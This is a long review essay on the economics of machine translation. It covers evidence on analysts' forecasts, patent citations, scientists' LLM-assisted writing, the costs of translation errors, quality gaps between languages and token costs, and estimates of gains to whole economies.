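The error in analysts' average forecast fell by 0.48% of the share price, relative to other companies. The average error was 2.14% of the share price, so this is a fall of 22%. On a $50 share, the average error would drop from $1.07 to $0.83. The fall is small compared with how widely the errors vary, at 6.5% of a standard deviation. The data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 0.2% to 0.8% of the share price.

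Forecasts for the typical company probably improved much less. Half of the errors in the data were 0.30% of the share price or smaller, so they couldn't have fallen by 0.48% of the price. The average therefore seems to come from large improvements for a minority of companies whose forecasts had been far off. When Fang and Lin looked at individual analysts' forecasts, errors fell by 0.19% of the share price, or 15% of the average error. Companies with many analysts carry more weight in that analysis, so the smaller drop suggests that analysts gained less when forecasting for large, closely watched companies.

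Analysts also asked more about the countries concerned on earnings calls, where executives take their questions. The share of questions that named one of these countries rose by 0.44 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Most of the increase came from questions about exchange rates, tariffs and regional markets, and a little came from questions about suppliers, partners and competitors.

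Analysts' forecasts also followed foreign economies more closely. For companies that Google Translate did not yet affect, analysts forecast 0.18 percentage points more return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the company owns) for each extra percentage point of growth in the countries concerned. For affected companies, they forecast 0.39 points more. Actual returns rose by 0.63 points, so analysts still underreacted, but by less. The increase in their sensitivity to growth is only marginally significant. It did not appear for English-speaking countries or countries whose language Google Translate lacked, which is what we would expect if translation was the reason. Growth figures can be read without translation, but Fang and Lin use them as a stand-in for local conditions that are harder to measure.

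Investors reacted more strongly to the forecasts. When an analyst changed her forecast by 1% of the share price, the price used to move by about 0.71% over three days, compared with 0.95% with Google Translate. Investors could have used the free tool themselves, so the stronger reaction suggests that analysts were still telling them something they didn't know.

### Was it Google Translate?

Nobody observed analysts using the software, so the evidence depends on when companies became affected, and those dates vary less than a list of 108 languages suggests. Of the affected companies, 41% became affected in 2007 alone, and 61% had by the end of 2009. The financial crisis began in the same years. Most companies in the comparison group had few or no subsidiaries in the countries concerned. If the crisis made the earnings of mainly domestic companies especially hard to predict, the difference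 would look like an effect of Google Translate.

Fang and Lin found an effect for both the nine original languages and the later ones. This doesn't rule out the crisis as an explanation, because 38 of the later languages were added in 2008 and 2009. The improvement lasted more than four years, beyond the worst of the crisis, which is more reassuring.

Google added no languages from 2017 to 2019, but 135 companies still became affected in 2018 and 2019 by passing the 10% mark for the first time. Most of them had presumably expanded abroad, which could change forecast accuracy for reasons other than translation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the subsidiaries each company had when it entered the data, and the result held.

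The best evidence against these alternatives comes from comparing analysts with each other. A crisis or an expansion abroad should affect all analysts who follow a company, whatever languages they know, whereas Google Translate should mainly help those who can't read the local language and have no colleague to ask.

| Analysts | Fall in error, main version | Fall in error, same analyst and company over time |
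|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to know the language | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Likely to know the language | 0.03 (could be chance) | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| No colleagues covering companies in the country | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Colleagues covering companies in the country | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.04 (could be chance) |

The figures are percentages of the share price. The gap between analysts with and without helpful colleagues is statistically significant in both versions. The gap by language is significant in the main version but only marginally significant in the stricter one.

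The researchers had no data on which languages the analysts spoke, so they used software to guess each analyst's ethnicity from their name and assigned them the matching language. They assumed, for instance, that an analyst named Fadel Gheit knew Arabic. The software guesses ethnicity well, but many Americans with German surnames can't read German. Such errors put some analysts in the wrong group, so the true gap between the two groups may be larger than the measured one.

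*Lost in Translation? Analysts' Forecasts of Cross-Listed Firms* (Cho, Muslu and Koo, 2020) supports the idea that language was an obstacle for analysts. It examined foreign companies with shares listed in the United States and found that American analysts made larger forecast errors when the company's native language was harder for them. The link was weaker for analysts fluent in the language.

A later version of the translation study, the working paper Fang and Lin (2025), finds similar results for an international sample of analysts who cover foreign companies. Most of the evidence concerns statistical translation systems, which were much worse than today's software. Current tools may help analysts more, or the older systems' rough translations may already have given them most of what they needed.

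### Chinese patents in English

Governments grant inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how their inventions work. The public gets little from this bargain if the people who could use the knowledge can't read it.

In September 2013 Google added Chinese patent applications, translated into English, to its free patent search engine. In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Buettner, Firat and Raiteri (2022) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing how often later patents by American inventors cited the translated Chinese patents and patents that Google translated only in 2016. Citations of the Chinese patents rose relative to the comparison group, though the paper's abstract doesn't say by what percentage.

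The upgrade both translated the patents into English and added them to a search engine that engineers already used, so some of the extra citations could have come from easier searching rather than translation.

A citation also doesn't prove that an inventor learned anything from the cited patent, because patent examiners add citations too. An examiner may, for example, cite a Chinese patent that undermines an American's claim to be first. Society gains when the examiner refuses a monopoly on something that isn't new, but that is a different benefit from an American engineer getting an idea from a Chinese patent.

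*Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion* studies Japanese inventions from before machine translation was very useful for technical text. After a change to American law in 2000, the US patent office began publishing applications before deciding whether to grant them, which made English versions of many Japanese inventions available sooner. Using this change, the study estimates that language accounts for almost half of the extra time Japanese knowledge took to reach inventors in the United States compared with inventors in Japan.

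After the change, only companies with little research of their own or little business in Japan learned of Japanese inventions significantly faster. Companies with more to gain from the Japanese documents had apparently been translating them already. The speed-up was also larger for high-quality inventions. Although these are the ones most worth paying to translate, a company can't tell which patents are important until it has read them.

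Someone who pays for a translation generally has to choose the document before she knows what is in it. If one foreign patent in 200 is useful to her, she may have to pay for 200 translations to find it, while free translation lets her skim all 200. The study doesn't measure the effect of machine translation, because its English texts came from the applicants rather than from software. However, its plain-language summary suggests that specialised machine translation could greatly affect how knowledge spreads.

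### Scientists who write in a second language

Scientists publish most influential research in English, so many have to read and write in a foreign language. Tatsuya Amano, a conservation scientist who led a study of the extra work this involves, told Times Higher Education that science could be losing "a huge contribution" from people whose first language isn't English.

LLMs can help a Korean-speaking scientist write in English in at least two ways. She can draft a paper in Korean and have it translated, or she can write in imperfect English and have the LLM correct it, which isn't translation. Simpler tools could already correct English before LLMs, and *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English? (2025)* cites two studies in which the writing assistant Grammarly substantially improved students' English. Both uses of LLMs can produce the same polished English, so researchers who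 look only at finished papers can't tell which one a scientist used, or whether an LLM largely wrote the paper.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 2.1 million preprints, papers scientists post online before peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

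To detect LLM use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and recorded how its wording differed from the originals'. They then flagged newer abstracts that showed the same signs. They counted a scientist as an adopter from her first flagged paper onwards, and compared the change in her output with that of similar scientists who had no flagged papers.

Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. It rose more for adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For those with white European names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. The first group's increase was nearly twice the second's on bioRxiv and SSRN.

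Kusumegi and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation. One difficulty is that a scientist counts as an adopter only once a detector flags a paper she has posted. Suppose she usually finishes one paper a year but has four ready in 2023. Each paper gives the detector another chance to flag her, so her busy year may look like a result of using an LLM when it is partly the reason she was flagged.

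The difference between groups has a similar problem. The detector probably misses scientists who heavily rewrite an LLM's text, which is easier to do in one's first language. Native speakers who use LLMs may therefore end up in the comparison group more often, which would make their measured gain too small.

Scientists in non-English-speaking countries have adopted AI writing tools faster than those in English-speaking countries. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries (2025)* estimates the share of AI-generated sentences in papers and follows the same authors over time. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points when the first author was in a non-English-speaking country and by 4.6 points when the first author was in an English-speaking one. So even if each user gained the same amount, scientists in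 non-English-speaking countries would gain more as a group.

### More papers or better papers?

The number of papers is a poor measure of what science gains, because a researcher could use the time she saves on writing to do another experiment or to split one experiment into two papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to have been accepted among those without signs of LLM use, but less likely among those with such signs. The researchers found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

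This finding means that editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will look at authors' reputations and universities instead, which would hurt many of the scientists whom LLMs had just helped. The finding doesn't mean that an LLM makes a given paper worse, since authors with weaker results may rely on LLMs more heavily, and heavy use makes the text more complex.

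*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance (2025)*, a study of social and behavioural scientists, reports more favourable results on quality. By 2025, AI-assisted writing was associated with about 57% more output in English-speaking countries and 97% more in countries whose languages are very different from English. There was no clear change in the quality of the journals that researchers in English-speaking countries published in, and researchers in the other group improved somewhat relative to them. On average, the extra papers therefore don't seem to have gone to weaker journals.

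Better English may help a paper less once a journal has accepted it. Wu and Schirmann (2023), in *English Writing Proficiency and the Diffusion of Scientific Ideas*, report that biomedical papers from mainly non-English-speaking countries get 7.7% fewer citations. In more than 30,000 articles from 20 journals, writing quality had little effect on citations, and the choice of journal explained much of the difference. But poor English may be one reason a paper ends up in a lesser journal, and comparing published papers can't show how often editors reject good studies because they are hard to read.

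Scientists also compete for jobs, grants and space in journals. If a journal publishes 100 papers a year however many it receives, a paper from Seoul that is accepted because its English has improved takes the place of another. Readers gain if the Korean study is the better of the two. They gain much less if every author submits twice as many papers and referees have to read them all.

### Managers and migrants

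*Language barriers in multinationals and knowledge transfers* (Guillouët, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) studied foreign-owned companies in Myanmar, where foreign managers supervise local middle managers. Its surveys showed that language barriers limited contact between the two groups. Its experiment offered the local managers free English courses rather than translation software, and the two may have quite different effects. A manager who has learned English can use it in an unplanned chat, while one with a phone app has to decide that the conversation is worth the trouble.

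Translation apps could clearly benefit migrants, but simply comparing the earnings of migrants who use them with those of migrants who don't would be misleading. Recent arrivals who barely speak the local language have the most reason to use an app, and they would earn less than other migrants with or without it. The app could therefore appear to lower earnings even if it helped every user find better work. An employment office could avoid this problem by giving the app to some jobseekers by lottery.

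### Do the least fluent gain most?

A tool that replaces a skill should help people who lack it more than people who have it. Analysts who don't know the local language and scientists in Asia fit this pattern, much like less experienced eBay buyers and the slower translators in Merali's experiment.

But none of these studies of analysts, patents and scientists tested anyone's language skills. Fang and Lin inferred them from names, and Kusumegi and colleagues from names and workplaces. If fluency explains the results for scientists, those with Asian names who work in English-speaking countries should gain less than those in Asia, because they use English every day. The difference was statistically significant only in biology. It may exist in other fields but be hard to detect, or scientists with Asian names may have gained more for reasons unrelated to English, such as greater pressure to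 publish.

In the Japanese patent study, the companies that gained had little research or little business in Japan. They may have had few Japanese speakers, but they also had less money and less reason to hire a translator. The study of Google's Chinese patents compares patents rather than readers, so it can't show which inventors benefited most.

The people in these data could also already do their jobs. Every analyst could read a balance sheet, and a before-and-after comparison of scientists' output works only for those who had published before. It can't measure the effect on a biologist in Vietnam who had never managed to finish a paper in English. She might gain more than anyone in the sample, or nothing if her real problem is a lack of equipment or of colleagues who know what journals want.

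The same pattern is less welcome for people who do know a foreign language. An analyst who reads Mandarin makes forecasts about as accurate as before Google Translate, but her colleagues have caught up a little, so her employer has less reason to pay extra for her Mandarin. That would fit the weaker demand for language skills that Frey and Llanos-Paredes found in American job advertisements.

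## Where do errors and weak language coverage limit the gains?

Machine translation is least valuable where a mistake is expensive and nobody checks for it, and in languages that software still translates badly. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate texts through chains of languages and back into English. The best model kept the meaning well enough to pass 97% of the time with widely used languages, but only 59% when the chains included languages such as Amharic and Quechua.

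### Why average quality is a poor guide to value

Suppose a company pays 10 cents a word for human translation and its sentences average 15 words. Each sentence that free software translates correctly saves the company $1.50. If one wrong term in a contract costs the company $20,000, that cancels the savings from about 13,000 correct sentences.

Quality scores don't account for the harm a mistake could do. Skorobogat and colleagues used a scheme that deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A critical error therefore counts the same in a hotel review as in the dosage of a child's medicine.

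People also disagree about what translation quality means. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026) analysed 79,286 social media posts and comments about machine translation. AI developers tended to link quality to a model's performance, while translators cared more about nuance.

### When is checking worth the money?

A buyer can compare the saving with the expected loss. Raw machine output is a better choice than human translation if

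S > p × L

where S is the money saved, p is the chance of a serious error and L is what that error would cost. (Strictly, p here is the extra chance, since human translators make serious errors too.) Checking the raw output is worth paying for if

d × p × L > c

where c is the price of the check and d is the share of serious errors it catches.

The table applies this to three invented documents of 1,000 words each. Human translation costs $100, raw AI output costs nothing and a check costs $60. Raw output contains a serious error 2% of the time, and a check catches 80% of those errors, so checked output contains one 0.4% of the time. A human translator working from scratch makes a serious error 0.3% of the time. The last three columns show the price plus the expected loss.

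| Document | Cost of a serious error | Raw output | Checked output | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | $50 | $1 | $60 | $100 |
| Supply contract | $20,000 | $400 | $140 | $160 |
| Dosage instructions | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $4,060 | $3,100 |

The company should publish the product description unchecked, have someone check the contract, and pay for human translation of the dosage instructions. With these numbers, a check pays for itself once a serious error would cost more than $3,750. It would also make sense to have a second person check the human translation. If she caught 80% of the remaining errors, the total cost would fall from $3,100 to $760.

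Buyers rarely know p, and d depends on the checker, because a post-editor on a low rate may hurry and miss more errors. Whether a risk is worth taking also depends on the alternative. If a paramedic can't reach an interpreter, her choice is between a rough translation and none, and a 2% risk of a serious error may be well worth taking.

The rule also assumes that whoever chooses the translation bears the loss. A public office saves $60 by skipping a check, but an applicant may lose her case if the office misreads her form. Buyers who don't expect to pay for errors will check too little. Making the office or the software company pay is difficult, according to Moorkens and Jannet (2026) in *Translation and data ethics*, because so many people contribute to an LLM and nobody can easily trace the cause of an error. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make harm from AI easier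 to prove, but later withdrew it. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class LLMs used for translation as high-risk.

### Testing translations by what people can do with them

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) tested whether translations were fit for a particular purpose. Four open models translated 360 short English passages into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Each passage was about one person, such as an architect discussing her career, so native speakers who counted the people in each translation should always have found one.

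| Model | Automatic quality score | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.4 | 78% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 82.8 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 78% |

These are simple averages over the three languages. EuroLLM had the highest quality score, but readers of its translations got the count wrong more than a fifth of the time. Typically a model had changed "her" to "his", which made it seem that there was a second person. The top three quality scores are within a point of each other, so a buyer who relied on them could not have told that Gemma was much better at this task. All four models are small, and the leading commercial systems may well do better.

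The researchers also had seven AI players negotiate in a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards them for keeping small armies. Four players wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with a model translating between the groups. The quality score fell sharply when a model added phrases like "here is the translation", but these phrases had almost no connection with how the game went. The score barely changed when a model turned "disarmament" into "armament", even though games with more of these reversals had more failed orders and more clashes over territory.

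This evidence is weaker than the counting task's. The 75 games had only 46 reversals, the correlations were modest (just over 0.3), and the players' overall points depended little on translation. In German, players even coordinated better with translation than without it, perhaps because the translated messages were more formal.

### Errors in public services

Mohammed and colleagues cite 2023 reports in the Guardian and Rest of World about asylum applications that failed after software translated "I" as "we", making it look as if more than one person was applying. The reports show that such errors can be disastrous, but not how common they are.

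Many officials use translation software without much guidance. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals, 33% of whom had used machine translation at work. Most of this use was in health and social care, but some was in legal, emergency and police services. Few users had formal training, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT. An employer can't weigh the risk of errors if it doesn't know its staff use the software.

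*Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* ("What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?"), a Finnish article, collects 14 responses from organisations and experts, including the police's language services and the board that registers legal interpreters. The respondents consider human translators indispensable and raise concerns about citizens' rights and data security. Many of them employ, train or represent translators, so their conclusion isn't surprising, but they also know better than most people how much harm a mistranslated police interview can cause.

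### Why fluent mistakes are hard to spot

Readers lose more trust in a translation over clumsy wording than over a wrong meaning, according to Carpuat and colleagues, even though the wrong meaning can mislead them more. The clumsy sentences of older statistical systems gave readers a reason to be careful. Newer systems write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the original language has little besides fluency to judge the translation by.

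Some users check a translation by translating it back into their own language. Carpuat and colleagues report that this makes people more confident in the translation but doesn't improve it. Back-translation can also hide errors. If software uses the Czech word for a female nurse when the nurse is a man, translating the Czech back into English still gives "nurse".

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 items that leading systems get wrong. Contributors could submit an item only if at least eight of ten systems failed it, and each item comes with rules stating what a translation must get right. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, which implies that the nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for female nurses.

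On the 911 texts in the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 37% to 44% depending on which AI model applied the rules. When the same AI models judged its translations without the rules, they scored them 72 to 95 out of 100. The researchers picked these texts for their difficulty, so the pass rate doesn't measure performance on ordinary texts. The gap between the pass rate and the scores shows that an AI judge can miss serious errors for much the same reason that an AI translator makes them.

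People who knew both languages missed many of the errors too. In a smaller sample, they gave human translations 81 points and Gemini's 77. After they read the rules, the scores were 91 and 68.

The models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when they got the rules before translating, but only to 13% when they had to write their own rules first. So a client who knows which details matter can make serious errors less likely by listing those details in her instructions. However, the people who wrote the test's rules had already seen the models' mistakes, and few clients have that advantage.

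### The quality gap between languages

Most languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text for software to learn from. Skorobogat and colleagues translated 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and back into English, and an AI judge scored the results. The table shows the pass rates of the best model and the runner-up on the low-resource chains.

| Languages in the chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
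|---|---|---|
| Widely used (average of three chains) | 97% | 89% |
| Medium-resource (average of three chains) | 95% | 81% |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 79% | 60% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40% | 4% |

Each chain involves five translations, so small losses build up. If every step were equally reliable and errors were independent, Gemini's success rate per step would be about 99% with widely used languages and 83% in the South American chain. But translating from English into Portuguese is easy, so the success rate for steps that involve Quechua and Guarani must be below 83%.

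Translation quality is also harder to measure in low-resource languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human raters find these languages particularly challenging. A buyer of Guarani translations therefore faces a higher chance of error and has a less reliable estimate of that chance.

Models can often understand a language that they can't write. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents a system from Meta that translates from 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and into about 1,200. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues estimate that it raises the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400. If software can read a weaver's language but not write it, a foreign customer can understand her messages, but she can't read the replies in her own language.

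### The cost gap between languages

LLM companies charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or a single character. The same content takes more tokens in most languages than in English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens for the same news texts in widely used 2026 models. The median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model.

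| Language | Fewest tokens (English = 1) | Most tokens |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| Arabic | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| Hindi | 1.34 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The number of tokens needed for Hindi and Khmer text depends heavily on the model. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found the same for Bengali, which needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o and 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

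Some of these gaps are shrinking. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, compared OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 methods of splitting text on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Hindi fell from 5.4 times the English count to 1.5, but Amharic only fell from 10.0 to 6.8. (Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but the token counts are easy to reproduce.)

These price differences hardly matter for translation itself, where poor quality is a much bigger obstacle than the price of tokens. Zouhar and colleagues paid about 20 cents to have LLMs translate a thousand items averaging 20 words, or about a thousandth of a cent per word. Even at seven times that price, an LLM would cost less than a thousandth of the 10 cents per word assumed for a human translator.

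The cost matters more in long conversations, because the software may resend the whole history at every turn. In a simulation by Serval using Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices, a French conversation moved into a higher price band at turn 29, while an English one did so at turn 41. At the widest gap, the French conversation had cost 112% more in total than the English one.

### Most to gain, weakest tools

Nearly half of all web content is in English, though only about 5% of people speak it natively, according to *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025). A Polish speaker can already read a great deal online in Polish, but someone who speaks only Quechua can read very little. Good translation would therefore give the Quechua speaker access to much more, but she also gets the worst translations.

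Suppose a translated page is worth $2 to the Polish speaker and $6 to the Quechua speaker, and a serious error costs either of them $20. If 1% of pages contain a serious error, the Polish speaker gains an average of $1.80 a page. The Quechua speaker gains an average of $4 a page if 10% of pages contain one, and nothing if 30% do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why improving a weak tool, as the online retailer did with its Arabic, Japanese and Polish search, can be worth more than perfecting a good one.

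Misra and colleagues at Microsoft compared AI use across 147 countries and territories. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where the main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of this gap is associated with differences in income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for those, they estimate that AI use in the low-resource-language countries would rise by 2.1 percentage points if language were no obstacle, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 3.8.

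The estimate covers all uses of AI, not just translation, and classifying countries by language is difficult. For example, the study counts Ivory Coast as a low-resource country and Benin as a high-resource one, although French is the official language of both.

Translation tools can also be hard to use, even when the model is good. Migrant workers from Myanmar in Thailand struggled with online translation partly because they had trouble typing Burmese, as Moorkens and Jannet report.

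### Does AI translation strengthen English?

LLMs may carry the patterns of English and other large languages into smaller ones. Developers train them mostly on English, and Skorobogat and colleagues found that models almost always reason in English, whatever language they answer in. Moorkens and Jannet cite research showing that the grammar of large languages can carry over into translations into small ones. They also describe a model that writes about bacon and eggs when asked to write about breakfast in Urdu.

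AI tools that work badly in a language may also push its speakers to use English instead. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. English was strongly overrepresented in conversations from Asian and African countries, especially where models handled the local languages badly. The pattern may be weaker now, because early adopters probably knew more English than other people in their countries and models have since improved.

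But translation lowers the need to learn English. A Polish engineer who can read any manual in Polish, and write in Polish for readers abroad, has less reason to spend years on English lessons. The weaker demand for foreign languages in American job advertisements suggests that translation software can reduce the value of a language skill, though it doesn't show that demand for English is falling elsewhere.

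Both sides could be right, because English can become more common in documents while fewer people need to know it. A Korean scientist who uses an LLM to publish in English adds to the number of English papers without having to learn the language well. The argument that fewer people need English seems stronger for Polish or Korean speakers, since the tools already work well in their languages. Speakers of Quechua or Amharic still get much better tools if they know English, so their incentive to learn it may even have grown.

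Needing less English would not make people less dependent on large technology companies. That dependence may be greatest for speakers of poorly served languages, because freely downloadable models are furthest behind paid ones in those languages. Gemma 4, one such model, trailed Google's paid Gemini 3 Flash by 8 percentage points with widely used languages and by 27 with low-resource ones. Some communities want control over their language data as well as better tools. Māori communities in New Zealand, for example, claim collective ownership of data in their language so that outside companies can't exploit it.

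## How large could the gains be for a whole economy?

Better translation is probably worth less than 1% of national income to a large economy such as the United States. Much higher figures, such as 6.9% and 20%, come from experiments with translators and other professionals, but they cover AI in all kinds of work. Economists can estimate a national total from individual studies by adding up the savings on translation, calculating the gain from extra trade, or extrapolating from experiments.

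### Savings on translation

Making a small activity cheaper can't free up many of an economy's resources. Economists express this with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in productivity ≈ (activity's sales ÷ GDP) × share of its cost saved

Frey writes that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. The 2021 figure is about 0.16% of that year's GDP. If the cost of translation halved, the gain would be half of that, or 0.08% of GDP, which is about $56 a year per American. This would raise the level of income once rather than add to growth every year.

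The $37 billion is probably too high. Frey doesn't say what it covers, and Slator's estimate for the whole world in 2025 is $30.85 billion, so it may be a worldwide total. The United States had about 73,900 translators and interpreters in 2025. At the median employee's pay of about $60,000, they would earn $4.4 billion, or 0.015% of GDP, and halving that cost would save less than 0.01% of GDP. Total spending on translation should be more than 0.015% of GDP, because agencies also pay for managers, software and offices. Neither figure includes translation done by people in other jobs, such as a bilingual sales assistant who translates emails.

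The saving also has to be in time or materials to count as a gain for the whole economy, because a cut in translators' pay only transfers money to their clients. The gain falls from 0.08% to 0.05% if we use the 31% reduction in time from the 2024 translator experiment instead of a 50% cut in price. Even 0.05% is too high if translators who lose work don't find something equally productive to do.

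On the other hand, the simple calculation leaves out the extra translation people buy when the price falls. The table includes the value of that extra translation, using the 0.16% share and again assuming that the cost halves.

| Elasticity of demand | Gain as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more) | 0.08% |
| 1.0 | 0.11% |
| 1.5 | 0.13% |
| 2.5 | 0.20% |

These figures already include some of the gains from trade. A seller who expects a Spanish product page to earn her $50 considers that when deciding whether to pay for the translation. The figures don't include a shopper's gain from finding a better coat, because the shopper doesn't pay for the translation.

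### Gains from extra trade

A country gains from trade because some imports are cheaper or better than what it could make itself. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many different trade models lead to the same formula for this gain:

new real income ÷ old real income = (λ₂ ÷ λ₁)^(−1/ε)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of a country's spending that go to domestic products before and after the change. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how strongly buyers switch to imports when imports get cheaper.

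Suppose better translation reduces the domestic share from 0.90 to 0.89. If ε is 5, real income rises by about 0.22%, because (0.89 ÷ 0.90)^(−1/5) is about 1.0022. If ε is 10, the gain is 0.11%.

A country's estimated gain is smaller when its buyers are more willing to switch, because the formula infers the fall in the cost of imports from the change in spending. If buyers switch readily, a small fall in cost is enough to explain the change, and a small fall doesn't save them much.

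The United States has fairly little to gain because imports are a small share of its spending. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, put that share at about 8%, including what companies spend on parts and materials. They review estimates that trade is worth 2% to 8% of GDP. Arkolakis and his co-authors calculated that all US foreign trade in 2000 was worth only 0.7% to 1.4% of real income, compared with having no trade at all.

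Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that better translation raised US exports on eBay by 10.9%. If we assume, very generously, that it would raise all US imports by the same percentage, imports would go from 8% of spending to about 8.9%. With an elasticity of 5, the gain would be only about 0.2% of real income.

### Why the eBay percentage doesn't apply to all trade

Applying the eBay study's result to a whole economy overstates the gains, because extra sales on one website can replace sales elsewhere. The economist Richard Baldwin used the study to argue that world trade should rise "a lot" as machines break down language barriers. Melitz and Toubal replied on the economics site VoxEU that the gravity model, which Baldwin also cited, mainly explains how countries choose between trading partners. They compare this to a new bakery opening nearer your home, where you may buy all your bread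 without necessarily eating more of it.

They also doubt that software can replace a common language. They estimate that translation accounts for about a third of a common language's effect on trade, and direct communication for the rest. Even buyers of standard commodities benefit from knowing the seller's language, perhaps because a late or spoiled shipment may lead to a court case abroad.

Better translation could even reduce foreign trade relative to domestic trade. Melitz and Toubal give the example of Switzerland, where many German and French speakers don't know each other's language. With perfect translation, a German-speaking Swiss company might buy from a supplier in Geneva instead of one in Munich. Switzerland would gain from this, although its imports would fall.

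Gurevich, Herman and colleagues (2021), in *One Nation, One Language?*, modelled a similar case, in which everyone in Quebec spoke both French and English. They estimated that Canada's exports would fall by 1.5%, because Canadians would trade more with each other, but that its real GDP would rise by 1.2%. GDP would still rise by 0.9% if only trade within Canada became easier, so most of the gain would come from domestic trade.

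The trade formula leaves out this gain. It assumes that a country's ability to supply its own market stays the same, so it counts the shift to domestic products as a loss. Countries with large language groups at home, such as Canada, Switzerland or India, may therefore gain more from translation than their foreign trade suggests. But the Quebec estimate is too high for software alone, because Gurevich and colleagues' measure can't fully separate communication from trust.

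Economists also have trouble using the formula for forecasts, because they need to predict how much the domestic share will change. Once it has changed, they still have to work out how much of the change is due to translation, since tariffs, exchange rates and oil prices can each easily move the share by a percentage point.

### The WTO's projections for 2040

In four scenarios, the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI will make world trade 34% to 37% larger by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and world GDP 12% to 13% larger. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025) call this the "40 by 40" effect in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, though none of the scenarios reaches 40%.

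Most of the projected gain has little to do with translation. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model, in which AI takes over tasks from workers and reduces the cost of trading. About half of the extra trade comes from lower trade costs. Language is one of five such costs, along with regulation, logistics, contract enforcement and distance. If each contributed equally, which is only a guess, language would account for about 3.5 percentage points of the extra trade.

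The WTO bases these cost reductions on gravity estimates, so Melitz and Toubal's objection may apply to them too. It also quotes the eBay study's working-paper estimate of 17.5% rather than the published 10.9%.

The projected total depends heavily on what the model includes. In 2024 the WTO projected that AI would raise trade by only 14% by 2040, even though it assumed larger productivity gains than in its newer model. The newer model adds lower trade costs, a fast-growing industry that sells AI services across borders, and faster productivity growth in the sectors that trade most.

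### From translators to the whole workforce

Merali used his translator experiment to estimate that LLMs will raise US productivity by 6.9% over a decade. The calculation in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* multiplies three numbers:

19.9% of tasks × 57% labour share of costs × 61.2% productivity gain = 6.9%

The first two numbers come from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who made a much lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Together they imply that AI can affect about 11.3% of the economy's costs. The third number involves the translators.

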